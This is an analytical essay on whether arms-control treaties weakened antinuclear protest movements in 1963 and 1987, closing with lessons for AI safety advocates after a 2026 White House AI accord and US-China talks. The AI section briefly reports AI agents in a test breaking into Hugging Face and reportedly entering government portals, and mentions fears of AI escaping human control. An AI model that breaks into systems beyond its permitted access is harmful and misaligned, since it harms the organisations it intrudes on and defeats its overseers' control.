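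But the 1963 treaty may not have made the later agreements possible. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of early cooperation between the superpowers, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly to an understanding that the United States and the Soviet Union reached between 1964 and 1966 on how NATO could share nuclear weapons without giving West Germany its own. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, similarly argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might have drawn them into war. On this view, the 1963 treaty and the later ones had the same cause, so the order in which governments signed them is little evidence that one led to another.

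The next step on testing took eleven years and still allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons. The argument that the 1963 treaty was a first step is stronger for superpower relations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty than for a full test ban.

### Does arms control lull people?

Research on lulling has mostly examined the fear that treaties make a country neglect its defenses, which is the opposite of the disarmers' fear. Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014), an essay by the arms control advocate Michael Krepon, collects testimony from the 1963 hearings that went well beyond the Joint Chiefs' worry about "euphoria". Edward Teller expected allies to sign while knowing that the treaty made it harder for the United States to help them. Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that pacts hailed as bringing peace often turned out to be a first step toward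 disaster. Robert Strausz-Hupé, a foreign policy hawk, objected to the "psychological atmosphere" the treaty had created, and he later said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would "nail down the lid on the coffin of NATO".

Krepon calls these warnings "false alarms", and NATO did survive. He also quotes Henry Kissinger's reply to similar fears about the 1972 missile agreements. Kissinger said that nobody should have to keep up tension with Moscow just to win support for weapons the country needed anyway.

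The best-known attempt to test the idea is political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones's study "Lulling and Stimulating Effects of Arms Control", published in *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), edited by Carnesale and Haass. Agreements might lull a country into spending less on defense, or they might stimulate spending on whatever they leave unrestricted. The book compared past agreements to see which common claims about arms control held up. According to *Foreign Affairs*, its finding on whether agreements lull the United States into spending less was "quite the contrary".

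There are good reasons why a partial arms agreement might lead to growth in the weapons or tests it still allows. Presidents need the votes of skeptical senators and often win them by promising new military programs, as Kennedy did with underground tests. A limit on one kind of weapon also frees money and people for the armed services to put into another. After the 1972 agreements capped missile launchers, the number of warheads per missile grew rapidly.

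The finding has limits, because the book had only a few cases to compare and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which existed to promote and negotiate such agreements, commissioned it. In the case of the 1963 treaty, the Vietnam War raised military spending from 1965 for reasons unrelated to testing. Critics remain unconvinced. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* argued that the 1996 ban belonged to a line of agreements, going back to the naval treaty of 1922, that bred complacency and weakened American resolve. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) publishes remarks from a 2025 symposium on what it calls myths about arms control that persist despite a century of contrary experience.

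There is less research on whether treaties reassure the public. The Nautilus Institute summarizes a report that considers two explanations for the changing views of college-educated Americans in the Kennedy and Khrushchev years. They may have come to trust the Soviet Union more, or they may only have become less afraid of war and so more open to new information about it. Polls taken around the signing fit the second explanation better, since fear of war had fallen sharply by the spring of 1963 while hopes of a settlement with Moscow had hardly changed.

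Spending figures cannot show whether the 1963 treaty made the people who had marched against testing complacent, because a treaty can quiet a protest movement while the military budget grows. Both happened in the United States after 1963.

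## Why did the movement revive in the late 1970s, and did it fade after the next treaty?

The American antinuclear movement stayed small for more than a decade after the 1963 treaty, then grew to many times its old size between 1977 and 1982. A change in public opinion does not explain this growth. In *More Than a FREEZE*, a study of the American peace movement of the 1980s, Kemper finds, as Fiske did, that Americans' views on nuclear weapons were stable. The revival owed more to a run of alarming events and to organizations that had survived the quiet years.

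### A run of alarming events

The end of the Vietnam War in 1975 freed activists to campaign against nuclear weapons again, but few did so at first. History News Network's *An Anniversary to Celebrate If You Oppose War*, a short history of SANE, describes the postwar years as a time of exhaustion in which the group survived "but just barely", and dates its recovery from October 1977.

In 1977 American newspapers reported plans to make neutron bombs for use in Europe. The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen bomb designed to kill mainly by radiation and to do less damage to buildings than an ordinary nuclear warhead. Opponents found it easy to attack a weapon that would kill people and spare property, and Europeans protested. President Carter put off production in 1978.

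Local groups had already been fighting nuclear power plants for several years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident was a trigger event, a sudden public event that brings people into a movement. According to the International Disarmament Institute, the accident and a 1980 leak at the Indian Point plant near New York City showed environmentalists and peace activists that they could work together. Fear of reactors could now add to fear of the bomb, and people living near a plant faced a nuclear danger close to home, as people near the Sentinel sites had in 1969.

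Relations between the superpowers also worsened. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three accurate warheads that could reach Western Europe. The Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* describes NATO's "dual track" response of December 12, 1979, in which the alliance offered to negotiate limits on the SS-20 and said that if the talks failed, it would place 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983. Twelve days later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the second SALT treaty from the Senate. In August 1980 newspapers reported that he had secretly adopted plans for a limited nuclear war. Many Europeans feared such a war would be fought on their soil.

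The revival began before Ronald Reagan, who is often credited with provoking it, became president in January 1981. Activists held a successful rally at the United Nations in May 1978. In a draft paper, *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, Heaney (2024) counted New York Times articles on antinuclear protest and found heavy coverage from about 1958 to 1965 and again from about 1977 to 1990. His search terms would also have picked up protests against reactors, so the rise in coverage around 1977 may be due as much to protests against power plants as to protests against weapons.

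Reagan made the movement much larger. He suggested that armies might exchange battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe without either superpower "pushing the button", and his secretary of state said NATO had considered exploding a warhead as a demonstration. In August 1981 Reagan reversed Carter's decision on the neutron bomb. Drawing on files from Reagan's presidential library, Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the reversal boosted "long dormant" American groups. By March 1982, more than half of Americans in one poll saw Reagan as a nuclear risk-taker.

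### What had survived the quiet years

The new movement built on older organizations. According to EBSCO, a financial crisis in the 1970s brought new leaders to SANE, and they rebuilt its membership. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief and peace organization, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist group, had kept working through the quiet years. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which doctors had founded in 1961 to explain what a nuclear attack would do, had become inactive, and the Australian pediatrician Helen Caldicott helped revive it.

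Some of the same people were involved too. Linus Pauling, who had organized the scientists' petition against testing, endorsed the new campaign's founding statement. So did Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser; Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the 1963 treaty in Moscow; and Bernard Feld, who had called that treaty an arms-control disaster.

The movement against the Vietnam War had trained many of the new organizers. Randy Kehler, who became the freeze campaign's national coordinator, had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft. Jo Seidita, who started the campaign in California with her husband, had worked for the antiwar presidential candidate Eugene McCarthy in 1968. Harold Willens, the millionaire who paid for much of the California campaign, had also opposed the war. But he advised Kehler to "scrap the 1960s retreads", because he thought veteran protesters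 would put off ordinary voters.

These groups had members, offices and experience, but they were asking for different things. In Kemper's view, the resources for a mass movement already existed, and the groups needed something to unite them.

### Randall Forsberg's call

Randall Forsberg, an American defense analyst, had started as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. *Calling to Halt*, a chapter by the historian Bradford Martin, describes how she learned there of the 1963 deadlock over whether to allow seven inspections a year or three. "Why not compromise on five?" she wondered. The question stayed with her, and she looked for a proposal that both governments and ordinary Americans could see as fair.

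In 1979 she presented her idea to a convention of more than 600 activists, and in April 1980 her institute published it as a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. The two countries already had about 50,000 nuclear weapons, she wrote, and planned to build 20,000 more. The Quakers, the Fellowship of Reconciliation and the antiwar religious group Clergy and Laity Concerned helped print and distribute the Call.

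Others had proposed a freeze before Forsberg. President Johnson had suggested one in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican, offered one as an amendment to the SALT treaty in 1979. The Quakers had asked for a freeze by the United States alone, and another coalition, Mobilization for Survival, had asked for a three-year halt to both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Forsberg's version left out nuclear power, applied to both superpowers and fit into one sentence. She thought education about nuclear war left people frightened and helpless unless it came with "something to work for".

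Like "Stop the tests," the freeze was a demand the movement could rally around. But governments could not partly satisfy it by moving tests underground, because it covered testing and building nuclear weapons anywhere.

Supporters of the freeze still had different aims. At the campaign's first national conference, in Washington in March 1981, some activists wanted a freeze for its own sake. Others, including Forsberg, saw it as a first victory that would lead to a challenge to military policy as a whole. The conference kept to the single demand, described at the time as "small enough to be achievable, and large enough to be inspiring". Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class".

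Forsberg also recalled that people had not wanted to hear criticism of the military after Vietnam, but that this was ending by 1980. Polls from that year don't support her. Kemper reports that support for ratifying the SALT treaty fell sharply in 1980, while more Americans wanted higher military spending. The freeze may have succeeded partly because people could support it while distrusting the Soviet Union.

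### How large the Freeze became

Kehler and other activists had meanwhile collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won there by about three to two on the day Reagan was elected president, and it passed in 30 of the 33 communities he carried. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns voted for a freeze at their annual meetings.

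On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. It was the largest protest rally in American history at the time; SANE's big rally in 1960 had drawn 20,000.

That fall, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze. About 18 million people voted, and 60 percent of them supported it. Maar counts wins in eight of nine states. Wittner (2009) counts nine of ten in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, probably because he includes Wisconsin, which voted in September. Only Arizona rejected the proposal. In California, Reagan's home state, organizers gathered more than 700,000 signatures and won 52 to 48 percent.

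The campaign also had far more active supporters than the test ban movement. SANE's membership in 1984 was four times its size in 1958.

Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent for a freeze, with 20 percent opposed, but leaders of the campaign described their support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". In one New York Times and CBS poll, 72 percent favored a freeze, but the numbers roughly reversed when people were told it would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Over 80 percent of Americans wanted the superpowers to stop making nuclear weapons, and almost the same share opposed disarming alone.

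The European movement grew at the same time, mostly in opposition to the planned missiles. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London, Paris, Rome and Amsterdam in 1981 and 1982, and in October 1983 about five million people demonstrated around the world. Membership of Britain's CND rose from 9,000 in 1980 to over 100,000 in 1985. In December 1982, 30,000 women linked arms around the nine-mile fence of the air base at Greenham Common in England, where 96 cruise missiles were due to arrive. The Europeans had a visible local danger to oppose, and some complained that American activists did too little about the missiles.

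### How the Reagan administration responded

Reagan sometimes attacked the campaign in public, blaming "foreign agents" for manipulating it, though he granted that most of its supporters were sincere. Files Maar found show that his staff took it very seriously. In April 1982 a White House aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze was likely to push aside almost every public issue except jobs. He doubted that officials could neutralize the movement and advised them not to mock people whose beliefs might be moral ones. Another aide argued that the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted the word "freeze."

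The Reagan administration adopted much of the movement's language. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters, "I'm with you!" He had already offered the "zero option" in November 1981, under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20s and older missiles of the same kind. Many observers considered the offer propaganda because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which it did. In May 1982 Reagan proposed talks on cutting long-range weapons.

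On March 23, 1983, while the House of Representatives was considering a freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles before they reached the United States. Critics called it Star Wars. Edward Teller, who had campaigned against the 1963 treaty, had written to Reagan the previous July that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. The letter shows that an ally saw the plan as a way to stop the movement, but not that this was Reagan's reason for pursuing it. Some historians think he had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and would have pursued missile defense anyway. Whatever his motive, he could now promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which sounded better than a freeze that would leave 50,000 of them in place.

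The demand for a freeze was simple and so easy to copy, and conservatives in Congress introduced a "freeze" that would begin only after the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their forces to equal levels. On May 5, 1983, the House passed the original freeze resolution with 278 votes, but amendments had made it advisory. Later that month Congress approved $625 million for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution that fall.

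### The decline before the treaty

The American campaign was already weak by the end of 1984, three years before the next treaty. According to Kemper, it had used up its money and volunteers on that year's elections. Reagan won easily, and his Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, had supported both a freeze and new missiles. The campaign had no simple answer to Star Wars, Reagan's missile defense plan, because a freeze did not obviously cover it. The Soviet Union had also hurt the campaign by shooting down a Korean airliner in September 1983.

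Historians give different weight to these causes. Maar thinks Star Wars did the most harm, helped by politicians who adopted the freeze in name but not in substance. Martin thinks the movement was too polite, with no militant wing to frighten politicians into making concessions to the moderates. But Europe had militants, including women who blockaded the base at Greenham Common, and NATO's missiles still began to arrive there in November 1983.

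The evidence fits Meyer's view that governments can calm protest by seeming to listen. Reagan had changed his language and proposed negotiations but had not signed any agreement to limit nuclear weapons, so the movement could lose momentum even without a treaty to reassure people. An election defeat and running out of money would also have hurt the movement, whatever Reagan said, and the record does not show how much each factor contributed.

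The movement lost momentum but did not disappear. In 1986 the United States still had about 500 peace organizations with budgets above $30,000, and hundreds of people walked from Los Angeles to Washington for disarmament. But the organizations had no common demand. Some lobbied for arms control, some opposed American policy in Central America, and some taught nonviolence.

SANE and the Freeze campaign merged in November 1987 into SANE/Freeze, which had more than 240 local groups, 24 state affiliates and 170,000 members, according to *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. Pressure for the merger had been building since the mid-1980s, so the treaty signed the following month did not cause it.

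### The treaty of 1987 and the end of the Cold War

On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They agreed to destroy all 2,692 of their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Gorbachev had accepted roughly the bargain that Reagan offered in 1981.

The treaty met the European protesters' demands but did not include the freeze American protesters wanted. Wittner gives the peace movement most of the credit. He quotes Reagan telling his secretary of state in October 1983 that if things got "hotter and hotter" he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons, and adds that Gorbachev said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. Kemper thinks it makes little sense to credit either the movement or the diplomats alone. The protests had failed to stop the missile deployment in 1983,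 and the breakthrough came only after Gorbachev took power.

In June 1988, soon after the treaty took effect, the United Nations held another special session on disarmament in New York. About 60,000 people demonstrated, less than a tenth of the 1982 crowd. The comparison is unusually fair because the city and the occasion were the same, but it does not show how much of the drop came after the treaty.

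Membership seems to have dropped later than the crowds did. SANE/Freeze lost members and influence after the late 1980s, which History News Network attributes to the end of the Cold War and its "sense of crisis". *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith, 1996) compared surveys of American peace organizations from 1988 and 1992. The organizations had turned from agreements between the two superpowers, such as a freeze, to broader ideas about international cooperation. The paper suggests that such ideas help a group keep going when its membership shrinks. SANE/Freeze took the name Peace Action in 1993. In 2009 it had 100,000 members and was still the country's largest disarmament organization.

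A few people kept protesting after the treaty. Some women kept their protest camp at Greenham Common until 2000, although the last cruise missiles had left in 1991.

### The two declines compared

| | After the 1963 treaty | After the 1987 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the governments agreed | To stop testing in the air, in space and under water | To destroy all ground-launched missiles of medium range |
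| What American campaigners had asked for | An end to all tests | A halt to testing, producing and deploying all nuclear weapons |
| American activism before the treaty | Near its peak, though SANE's advertising had slowed | Well below its 1982 peak |
| American activism afterward | Collapsed within about a year | Stayed low, and membership fell in the following years |
| Nuclear warheads | Soviet and American total rose from about 30,000 in 1962 to over 50,000 in 1980 | World total fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 23,000 in 2009 and 12,000 in 2023 |
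| What else changed | Détente, the Vietnam War, and growth in the Soviet arsenal | The Cold War and the Soviet Union ended |

Activism was weak after both treaties, but the number of warheads fell only after the second. That treaty explains little of the decline, because the missiles it banned carried only a small share of the world's warheads and both countries could keep the nuclear material from them. Much larger cuts followed in 1991. In July the superpowers signed a treaty reducing long-range weapons, and in the autumn President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, although no treaty required it and there were no mass protests. Both governments had less reason to keep such large arsenals once they no longer expected to fight each other.

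Writing from the British left in *After Exterminism*, Bromley and Rosenberg (1988) called the end of the missile dispute "symbolic (if illusory)" and predicted no decisive reversal of the arms race. They expected NATO to replace the lost missiles with other weapons. Their reasoning would have been right about 1963, but it was wrong this time because they, like almost everyone else, did not foresee that the Cold War would end so soon.

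Arsenals shrank after 1987 even as protest faded, so they do not always grow when protest declines. This does not prove that protest is unnecessary. Wittner could reply that the marches of the early 1980s had already influenced Gorbachev and that the cuts of 1991 were a delayed result. Comparing the periods after 1963 and 1987 cannot rule this out, because they differ in what the treaty covered, how strong the movement was when the leaders signed, and whether the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies.

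The two cases do not prove that treaties weaken movements. In 1963 the decline followed so closely that the treaty was probably one of the causes, but by 1987 most of the American movement's fall had already happened. SANE's 1960 rally is evidence against the idea, since it took place under an earlier agreement, the moratorium on testing, though campaigners then still had a permanent ban to demand.

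Heaney's figures cover a longer period, from 1944 to 2020, and suggest that protest doesn't reliably track the level of danger. He found no link between the setting of the Doomsday Clock and the amount of newspaper coverage of antinuclear protest. Coverage was higher when a Republican was president, but this doesn't explain the second decline, which took place under Reagan and Bush. Heaney warns that his results are only correlations. That part of his study covered 19 elections, with only two large waves of protest.

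## What does this suggest for AI safety advocates after an agreement?

AI safety advocates want governments and companies to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Many fear that a system much more capable than people could escape human control, and some think it could kill everyone. In the fall of 2026, the American government reached two agreements related to these fears, one with six AI companies and one with China. Both are much weaker than advocates wanted. Like the test ban movement in 1963, advocates have to decide how to treat a partial agreement and whether it will reduce their public support.

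### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration prefers for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, the accord is a single page and the companies signed it voluntarily. They promised four layers of control:

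1. Each company monitors its models during training and after release for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audit reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

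Trump called this "tremendous self-policing" and "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the AI industry. None of the four layers limits how capable a company's models may be. The 1963 treaty also left governments free to keep improving their weapons, but it banned one kind of test outright.

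The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster. Two government dates fall in the same period:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump meets the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Miami |
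| December 31, 2026 | Each company has an internal team and an outside auditor, and announces how it will introduce the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls are in place, and a board committee meets to review compliance |
| About February 1, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal agencies, reports on AI's risks and opportunities |

Some of these promises are weak. The companies say only that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for the audits. The companies may therefore hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

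AI companies also face pressure from existing law. In July, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to demand testimony from executives. The Super Intelligence Force is considering whether existing liability laws could apply to wrongdoing by AI companies.

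### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that under the wider dialogue, the two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents and compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

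Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither has explained how it would work. An officer who spends two seconds approving a machine's recommendation would count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

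The closest nuclear parallel is the 1963 hotline, which let the superpowers talk in an emergency but did not limit any weapons. It was useful, but people did not mistake it for disarmament. Xi and Trump were also far apart on limiting AI. In Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi calls for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the same gathering of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the two met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

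### Protests since the accord

Protests against AI have continued since the accord, but they are small. On October 20, three weeks after the signing, activists held walkouts and rallies across 50 American cities and campuses under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". They wanted development halted until Congress and the public could set rules. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The organizer was Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions had launched in August.

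On November 14 about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters and asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human mental abilities. The organizers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, a Greek report based on Agence France-Presse. Late that month hundreds marched in London for a pause in developing advanced AI. More than 300 had marched there in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

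These figures do not show a trend. The two San Francisco rallies had different organizers, and one was on a Tuesday and the other on a Saturday just before the summit. "Hundreds" in November could be more or fewer than the February crowd. The protests do show that the accord did not satisfy existing campaigners. But even the American Student Peace Union took some months to collapse after the 1963 treaty, so two months of continued protest is weak evidence that the AI movement will last.

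More people support AI regulation than protest turnout suggests. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72 percent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written before the accord. Polls on nuclear issues showed the same gap between opinion and action for decades.

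Warnings have also kept coming from inside the companies that signed. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In Meyer's account of the nuclear movement, protest grows when experts who are losing an argument inside the government take it to the public. Wang only partly fits this pattern, since he works for a company and supports building a different kind of AI future, but a warning from a signer's own chief AI officer makes it harder for officials to present the accord as a solution.

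### What campaigners take from earlier movements

AI campaigners have looked to several earlier causes. In the Transformer article, Joseph Miller of the protest group PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which won over the public quickly although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. But the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, and Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807. Slavery itself lasted about three decades more. That would be much too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI within a few years. In 2023, the writer Erik Hoel recommended copying the climate movement's "panic, lobbying, and outrage."

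Nuclear history has appealed most to people who want a treaty. In May the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The superpowers reached that treaty out of shared interest while the protest movement was quiet, so a similar AI treaty might need common ground between Washington and Beijing more than mass protest. It would also have to restrain the United States and China themselves, whereas the 1968 treaty barely restrained the superpowers.

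Protesters deserve more credit in other cases. By the late 1950s Sweden could have built a nuclear weapon, and most Swedes favored one. Opinion turned in the 1960s, activists campaigned against the bomb, and the governing Social Democrats risked a split. Sweden formally gave up its program in 1968. But the government also doubted that a few bombs would deter anyone, and it wanted the money for the welfare state. In Kazakhstan, the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement forced the Soviet government to cancel most of one year's nuclear tests. European campaigners against genetically modified crops had in effect stopped new approvals by 1999, despite the industry's money and without an accident to point to. Their success is encouraging for AI campaigners because it suggests that a movement can win before a disaster.

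It is very hard to estimate how much protest contributed in any of these cases. Its contribution is the chance of the outcome with the protests minus the chance without them, and neither number is known. An outcome that happened was not necessarily certain, so subtracting the chance without protests from 100 percent gives protest too much credit. Any percentage depends on a judgment about what governments would have done otherwise, and for Sweden or Kazakhstan, reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

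The choice of cases matters too. A list of technologies that governments gave up leaves out the ones they kept despite protest. It can also miss early successes, because a technology nobody built tends to look unworkable in hindsight.

AI may be harder to restrain than any of the technologies on such a list. Politicians regard it as vital to national strength and economic growth. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose the others. Companies could profitably replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments could move open-air nuclear tests underground, but a company that paused its most advanced models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

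### Would an agreement reassure people about AI?

After an agreement, people may decide that the danger has shrunk. In 1963 they were partly right, because the tests that put strontium-90 in milk had ended. The accord cannot bring that kind of relief, because at best it would prevent accidents, and the public would not notice their absence. Officials can still reassure people, as the White House did at the December meeting when it repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be correct, as was the Atomic Energy Commission's comparison of fallout with medical X-rays.

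The people most easily reassured may be those who already work on AI safety. In 1963 the test ban seems to have reassured student activists more than the general public. Many AI safety researchers work at the companies that signed the accord or know people who do. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some in the field still see certain companies as "good guys". If these researchers conclude that auditors now have the problem under control, the movement could lose some of its most knowledgeable members without any visible change in the polls.

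### Incidents that the public never hears about

A danger can also drop out of public view without getting smaller, as nuclear testing did when it moved underground. According to the law firms' descriptions of the accord, audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board. A company could follow all four layers without ever telling the public what its auditors found.

The alert channel between the United States and China could also keep AI failures out of the news. Washington and Moscow kept their complaints about leaking underground tests out of the newspapers, and two governments that privately warn each other about AI failures would have a similar reason to keep quiet. News of a serious failure in either country would strengthen the case for regulating AI in both.

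However, AI incidents are harder to hide than leaks in the Nevada desert. When an agent breaks into another organization's computers, that organization can report it even if the developer would rather it didn't. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Veja reports that OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government portal and several American government sites. If such incidents continue, news of them could help the AI movement as the Soviet tests of 1961 helped the test ban campaign.

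Data centers are another visible target. One sign at the October rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that he worried about allying with people who misunderstood the problem, and gave data centers' water use as an example. The physicists who fought the Sentinel missile bases formed a similar alliance by stressing the danger to the suburbs, and they lost the suburban crowds once the bases moved. A campaign built on data centers could lose its supporters just as quickly if companies built the data centers elsewhere.

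### Demands and allies

The test ban movement lost "Stop the tests" as a shared demand once the treaty had met half of it. AI campaigners still have their demands, because the accord grants none of them, but they were less united to begin with. Some want a pause, others a freeze until Congress acts, and others a treaty with China. Transformer found little cohesion between Hollywood writers striking over AI, towns fighting data centers and researchers worried about extinction. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, said the climate movement holds together because its many factions share the goal of slowing the rise in temperature. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on one goal.

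Governments can also adopt a movement's language without meeting its demand. Xi and Bessent have both endorsed human control over AI, so both governments could claim to agree with a campaign whose main slogan was "Keep humans in control." Reagan weakened the Freeze campaign in a similar way when he began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. "Pause" is harder to adopt without acting on it, because outsiders can ask whether a company has stopped training larger models. Politicians could still redefine it, much as conservatives in Congress once drafted a "freeze" that would start only after an arms buildup.

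An agreement can also set allies against each other. The Japanese movement split in the week of the signing in 1963, over divisions that had formed years earlier. AI safety already has such a division. Transformer describes an older "inside game", in which researchers and policy experts try to persuade companies and officials, and a newer effort to build a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, has argued that a popular movement would end up promoting misguided proposals and that "perceived crackpot protesters" would embarrass the serious organizations. People who play the inside game have reasons to welcome the accord, since their contacts will do the audits and write the standards, while protesters have reasons to denounce it. If the two sides split over it, people will probably blame the accord more than it deserves.

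### Where the comparison with 1963 is weak

The 1963 treaty bound governments, which could check each other's compliance from a distance, whereas the accord binds companies. Outsiders cannot see whether a company has tested a model properly, so they depend on an auditor the company hires. The 1963 negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. By that standard, the accord covers activity that is hard to check without providing adequate verification.

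Companies are easier to pressure than governments in other respects. Customers can leave them, employees can quit or speak out, and regulators can demand their documents. Nobody could sue the Soviet Union when a nuclear test leaked radiation. But if the six signers became more careful and lost business to firms outside the accord, the danger might only move to those firms.

AI also develops much faster than nuclear arsenals did. The next limit on nuclear testing came eleven years after the 1963 treaty. A quiet period of that length would cover many generations of AI models, and a movement that took fourteen years to revive, as the antinuclear one did, might be far too late. Speed could also help campaigners, because new capabilities and accidents arrive every few months and give the public less time to forget.

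The AI protest movement is also younger and smaller than the test ban campaign was in 1963, when it had run for nine years and filled Madison Square Garden. AI protests still draw crowds in the hundreds, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". A movement this small cannot shrink much, so the accord is more likely to keep it from growing, an effect nobody will be able to measure.

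### Choosing the next demand, with a date

A movement that expects a partial deal can decide in advance what it will ask for next, but that demand has to matter to the people who joined for the first one. The nuclear record gives some support for planning ahead, since the campaigners who defeated plans to allow small nuclear explosions in 1993 and 1995 already knew that they wanted a complete ban. The test ban movement of 1963 also had a next demand, a ban on underground tests, but it failed to hold people because parents who had marched about fallout in milk had no stake in it.

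For AI, the obvious follow-ups to the accord are to publish the audits, extend the controls to other companies and write them into law. All three are sensible, but they are technical, like the arguments over seismographs and inspection quotas, and hard to turn into a slogan. A simple demand such as a pause can draw a crowd, and lobbyists can try to win the smaller ones in the meantime. Rogers suggests that the different groups meet regularly to look for a common aim, which would be easier before an agreement than while they are arguing over one.

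Fixed dates helped the nuclear campaigners more than open-ended promises did. The promise in the 1963 preamble gained force only in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to expire and countries without nuclear weapons could bargain over its extension. The 1992 law that halted American testing also set dates.

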